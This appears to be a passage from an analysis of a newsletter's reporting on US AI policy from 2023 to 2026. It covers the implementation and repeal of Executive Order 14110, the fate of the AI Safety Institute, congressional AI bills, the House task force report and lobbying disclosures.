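The newsletter relied on White House announcements when it reported that agencies had met their deadlines. Gold acknowledged in January that "we still don't know much of the substance" of what agencies were producing. The April and July stories attributed the claims to the White House but did not repeat this caveat or cite an outside check, although one had been available since February.

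Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) kept a line-by-line tracker of Executive Order 14110. Its researchers looked for public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheets, such as agency documents, official announcements and news reports. At 90 days, the White House claimed that agencies had finished all 21 requirements then due. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 as fully implemented and found 8 in progress. The researchers could not find conclusive evidence for the other two. For example, according to the fact sheet, the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, but the researchers found no specific information about it elsewhere.

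At the next check, the share rose to 71%, or 49 of the 69 requirements that the White House claimed to have completed within 180 days, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

An agency may have met a deadline without publishing a document, because some of the work was sensitive, including assessments of how AI could endanger power grids and other critical infrastructure. It is harder to tell whether the reporting requirement for developers had been implemented. The White House listed it as implemented in January 2024, but Stanford HAI still listed it as in progress that spring, partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply. In October, the White House said that companies had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters, but it still did not name the companies.

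The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had access to more information than Stanford did. It reviewed agency documents and interviewed officials about 13 requirements due by the end of March 2024, and found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that agencies had fully implemented all 13. GAO had chosen requirements with clear deliverables, mostly about management and hiring, so the result can't be generalized to the safety provisions. It is also stronger evidence that agencies completed the work than that they met the deadlines. The General Services Administration issued the final version of one framework on June 27, about three months after the auditors' cutoff.

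The White House's claims therefore seem mostly right, but a completed task could be a small step. Commerce met its deadline on cloud companies by issuing a proposed rule, which is not binding.

### Two forecasts about repeal

By summer 2024 the newsletter was also writing about what would happen to the order if Donald Trump won. The July 26 story predicted that if agencies finished most of the tasks first, a Trump administration "would have a much harder time repealing it".

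Agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under Executive Order 14110 by October 2024, but that did not prevent Trump from revoking the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, as GAO later recorded.

The reporters may have meant that the order's effects would be hard to undo, which is a better argument. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, judged in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* that the repeal itself "had little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the tasks. If so, the agencies' progress made the order easier to give up, since most of what it had produced would remain until someone dealt with it separately.

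In December 2024, after the election, Axios predicted more cautiously that Trump's promised repeal could be "more of a rebrand", since agencies would already have carried out much of the order and the order had largely avoided regulating companies. Axios said Trump might overhaul two parts, the reporting requirements and the standards for buying AI. It also warned that some tasks would fall due after he took office, including creating at least four AI research institutes by April 2025.

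On January 23, Trump signed an order telling officials to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to the text reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. He also wanted new versions of the budget office's memos within 60 days.

The White House (2025) released the replacement memos that April, and they support the forecast. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that the administration had kept the chief AI officers, their council, the governance boards and the public inventories of AI uses. Agencies still had to test risky systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and allow for human intervention. The memos merged Biden's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, "high-impact AI".

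Some of the changes were substantive. The new list of high-impact uses left out election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring their systems into compliance, 16 months later than under Biden. The purchasing memo favoured American-made AI and barred vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without an agency's explicit consent, but it kept most of the earlier principles. There was therefore less disruption to purchasing than the December story had predicted.

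### What lapsed and what survived

The reporting duty for developers ended when the order was revoked. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. The newsletter had been right to single out this duty as vulnerable. "Rebrand" also describes this part of the order least accurately, because the duty was the order's main direct requirement for AI companies.

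In August 2026, the Trump administration finalised a voluntary replacement for the order, a framework for testing the most advanced models. It had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The chief AI officer positions survived, but their role changed. An April 2025 fact sheet, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who would no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy". The December story had raised the question of whether Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort would eliminate the positions, but the new memo required every executive agency to have a chief AI officer. Compliance was still uneven. Agencies were supposed to publish new plans by September 30, 2025, and FedScoop, which also covers federal technology, found roughly 20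 plans and 14 AI strategies across 22 agencies.

The AI Safety Institute, which the December story did not mention, has changed the most. Commerce announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order, to help carry it out. In August 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. It had about 30 employees when Trump revoked Biden's order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Trump's January 23 order did not settle the institute's future.

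Commerce kept the body but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its testing work grew for a time. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. The center had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities and had a new director, Chris Fall, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

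The body's name changed again after September 29, 2026, when Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That November, an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

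## Following bills, the House task force and lobbying

The day after the first AI Insight Forum, Gold and Curi shifted their coverage from the chief executives to the committees that would have to write any law. Axios (2023) led the September 14 issue with four public hearings on AI that Congress had scheduled in one week. Curi wrote that the hard part would be the private negotiations, in which staff members would work through bills word by word.

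Two of the hearings ran at the same time on September 12, so some senators had to move back and forth. At one, a Judiciary subcommittee examined a framework of principles, not yet a bill, from its leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley. They wanted a new oversight body and licences for companies that build advanced AI. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define the systems it covers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested considering the most powerful models, high-risk uses of AI, and the data centres where models run. Seven weeks later, Executive Order 14110 set separate reporting rules for models and computing clusters.

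At the other hearing, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, promised a bill against deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI. The week's remaining hearings covered the government's use of AI. Senator Gary Peters said agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from companies and had to consider whether vendors would train commercial models on federal data. The Trump administration restricted such training in 2025.

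Gold interviewed Senator Michael Bennet, who wanted an independent agency to regulate large digital platforms and AI. He cited the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Communications Commission as models. He argued that Congress had failed to regulate social media and that an expert agency could develop rules case by case. Bennet admitted that some Republicans were nervous about adding an agency. Gold wrote that the proposal was "picking up steam in Congress", but the evidence came from Bennet and from Schumer, who said the idea had support at the forum. Congress has not created the agency.

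The most concrete proposal that week was the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Klobuchar, Hawley and two other senators introduced on September 12. It would ban deceptive AI-made political ads but exempt parody and satire. Curi expected the Senate to move faster on this subject because of the 2024 elections. That was partly right, since the bill passed committee but did not reach the floor.

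The CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent, seemed an easier bill to pass. Senator Cory Booker, a cosponsor, told Axios's Curi in February 2024 that the cost of building models was concentrating power and shutting out talented researchers. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI and Google among the bill's endorsers, along with the Center for AI Policy, which wants strict rules for such companies.

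### The House task force in 2024

On February 15, 2024, Axios (2024) reported that the House was about to form its own AI group. The source was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the group's new chair. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would be co-chair. Five days later, the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced the House AI task force, with 12 members from each party, ranging from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York progressive, to Michael Cloud, a Texas conservative.

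In its scoop, Axios Pro correctly reported the group's leaders and approximate size, but said it was designed to "pass legislation". Officially, the group's job was to write a report with principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals", in consultation with the committees that handle bills. The newsletter also kept calling it a "working group", which made it easy to confuse with the Senate's.

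Lieu told reporters that month to expect different bills each year instead of one 5,000-page bill, and Obernolte told Curi the work would take "years and years".

By June the obstacle was the House Republican leadership. Axios (2024) reported that Steve Scalise, the majority leader, was resisting new AI regulation. Jacob Helberg, who defended the Republican position, argued that companies would develop technology more slowly if they had to ask the government's permission. Hawley disagreed with his party's House leaders and said Congress risked repeating its mistakes with social media. Axios correctly predicted that partisan disagreement would make major AI legislation hard to pass.

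Curi asked Lieu about this resistance at an Axios event in September. Lieu replied that only one Republican leader had spoken out, and that "everything seems impossible until it happens". In its September 10 issue, Axios (2024) summarised his outlook as an uphill climb and said the task force's report was on track for the end of the year, and both judgments proved correct.

The next day, the House Science Committee approved nine bipartisan AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act. Axios (2024) took this as a sign that lawmakers wanted to act on AI that year. But the committee's vote is still the last recorded action on that version of the CREATE AI Act.

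The remaining chance was the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. In late September, Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch in the lame duck* (2024) warned that debates on AI, privacy and children's safety might end depending on who won. On Election Day, Axios (2024) reported that Schumer and Johnson were negotiating a deal that could include research bills such as the CREATE AI Act. An unnamed source said the talks were going well. Bias, disinformation, copyright and lost jobs were "next year's problems".

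A week later, Axios (2024) described ambitions to regulate AI as "all but dead". Republicans had won the Senate and were about to win the House, so they had little reason to bargain when they could wait. This forecast was right. The earlier one relied on a source close to negotiations whose outcome depended on an election in which the votes had not yet been counted. In December, Axios (2024) reviewed the year's failed AI bills. Senators John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján were already planning to reintroduce their bills on auditing and testing AI.

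### What the task force recommended

The task force gave its report to Axios first and released it on December 17, 2024. The report is 273 pages long, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes the introduction, which counts 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The law firm Steptoe gives 85 recommendations, as does the report's covering letter. The task force did not reconcile the two totals.

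The House task force wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors. A bank regulator, for example, would deal with AI in lending, and a health regulator with AI in medicine. The task force said that before passing a law, Congress should ask whether AI has created a new problem or whether an existing law already covers it. Lawmakers should then act in small steps as the technology changes, it said. It also recommended keeping a person involved in decisions with serious consequences and asked Congress to explore telling people when AI affects a decision about them.

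The House task force recommended monitoring the risks of open models and focusing on demonstrable harms and physical threats. Axios quoted it as saying that Congress should not impose undue burdens on developers without "clear, demonstrable risk". Companies that publish open models could be happier with this than with the Senate roadmap, which had said little about such models. But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so proof of serious harm might come too late.

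Reactions differed on whether to wait for evidence of harm before acting. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, praised the members for prioritising demonstrable harms over speculative ones. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that acting after the fact would let preventable harms persist. She wanted safety requirements early in development. The Center for AI Policy, which had dismissed the Senate roadmap, welcomed the report's support for standards, evaluations and research.

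Supporters of light regulation disagreed about how the task force handled state laws. Daniel Castro of ITIF liked the discussion of replacing them with a single national framework, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained that the task force "completely punts" on whether to do it. Congress was still arguing over this two years later.

The newsletter's best point was that Congress was preparing a stopgap spending bill that would keep key technology agencies underfunded, which Axios reported on the day of the release. Relying on existing regulators works only if they have the staff and expertise. In the article's opening, Axios reported that key Republicans were calling for more resources for the agencies. Obernolte said resources included money, but he thought many departments "have the resources that they need already".

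That article also said the task force had named no specific bills because members disagreed over wording. But the newsletter's other article that day said the report named the CREATE AI Act, and Representative Anna Eshoo had told Axios a week earlier that the act appeared throughout. The members probably mentioned the bill without asking Congress to pass it. In the sentence Axios quoted, they ask only for monitoring of the pilot "in preparation for a possible full-scale" version. By December the leaders had also stopped promising "policy proposals". They presented only principles and recommendations, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

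Early in 2025, Obernolte told Axios that he wanted a select committee on AI to get legislation started. Existing committees were resisting because they thought he wanted to take their jurisdiction.

### What the lobbying figures measure

The newsletter covered lobbying by going through the quarterly disclosures that organisations file with Congress. In the January 23, 2024 issue, Axios (2024) reported that OpenAI, which first registered to lobby in 2023, had spent $260,000 that year. Gold put the five largest technology companies' spending at $68 million, down from $70 million in 2022. Gold's figures for each company, in millions of dollars, were:

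| Company | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.0 | 19.3 |
| Amazon | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Google | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Apple | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Microsoft | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Sum | 68.8 | 67.7 |

The company figures for 2023 add up to the stated total, but those for 2022 fall more than $1 million short of that year's total. Rounding may explain some of the gap. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, gave nearly $69 million for 2022, which fits the company figures better. Spending therefore fell by about 1.6%, and Gold's main conclusion that it was roughly flat is sound.

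These totals cover all lobbying, not just lobbying on AI. Companies must list the issues they lobbied on, but they do not have to disclose how much they spent on each. Amazon's total also covered e-bikes, telehealth and climate policy. Microsoft's total fell in 2023, even though its president testified on AI and attended Schumer's forum that September. OpenAI's total is a closer measure of AI lobbying because AI is its business, though it also lobbied on subjects such as privacy and cloud computing.

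Gold listed Amazon's other subjects, so a careful reader could see that the total covered more than AI. The newsletter's earlier roundup, for the third quarter of 2023, was less precise. Axios wrote that companies in many sectors were "spending big on artificial intelligence, per federal filings", but the filings cannot show how much was spent on AI. AARP, which represents older Americans, spent $3.9 million on lobbying that quarter, and AI in hiring was only one of its subjects.

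The same roundup was better on who was lobbying, noting that AI appeared in filings from the recording industry, major sports leagues, Coca-Cola and Nike. Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations* later showed how common this was. The advocacy group, which wants tighter limits on corporate power, searched lobbying disclosures from 2019 to 2023 for AI and related issues. It counted more than 3,400 lobbyists in 2023, 120% more than in 2022. Of these, 80% worked for industries outside tech, which the newsletter's five-company total leaves out.

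A count of lobbyists has different faults. It gives someone who raised AI at one meeting the same weight as someone who worked on nothing else, and it doesn't measure spending. Some of the increase may also come from clients adding AI to filings they were already making because the subject was fashionable. Still, Public Citizen's count is better evidence of how widely interest in AI had spread, while the newsletter's totals show which companies spent the most on lobbying of any kind.

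Neither measure covers influence that falls outside the disclosure law. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder that is backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who ran the forums with Schumer, each had a fellow funded this way, according to Lazzaro. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law on staff exchanges allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

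Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would bind companies now. The arrangement deserved scrutiny, but the results fit that theory poorly. Blumenthal proposed licensing AI developers, which would bind companies directly, though it might also suit large ones that can afford to comply. The other three senators produced a roadmap that did little about long-term risks. It is also hard to tell whether the fellows changed the senators' views or the senators chose fellows who already shared them.

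Neither of the newsletter's two 2023 lobbying roundups mentioned the fellows. Fellowships don't appear in lobbying filings, so a review of filings would miss them. Subscribers trying to influence the Senate's plans would still have wanted to know who was paying people in the offices drafting those plans.

### What became of the bills

The Congress that ended in January 2025 passed none of the main proposals in the September 2023 issue. In February 2024, Rounds had more accurately predicted to Gold that AI measures would pass as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress put AI provisions in that bill in December 2024. It did so again a year later, with rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press.

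Trump signed one separate bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. Axios reported that July that the CREATE AI Act was stalled "despite once being seen as an easy lift". Trump's AI action plan supported the research resource, but the NSF, which runs it, faced steep budget cuts.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had served on the task force, still hoped in June 2025 that Congress would take up its recommendations that year, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). On June 4, 2026, Obernolte, the task force's former chair, released his first major proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They wanted comments before introducing the bill, according to the Office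 of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would override some state laws.

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan and Scott Franklin, another Republican from the task force. It would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In December 2024, Obernolte had said Congress had "some runway" to work through its disagreements.

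House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Gold, still covering the subject but now for the news site Semafor, reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). In November, Lieu wanted to use the lame-duck session to pass a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", according to his House website.

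By December 4, 2026, three proposals led the debate, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the June draft would have.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, similar to the licensing that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted in 2023. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it, though Trahan was still talking to him. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to check models.

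The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Beyer wrote the draft with Sara Jacobs, another Democrat from the task force, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models grow more capable and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They see timing as the draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

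Any of these bills still unfinished when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then take control of Congress, which should make committee time easier to get. They will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.
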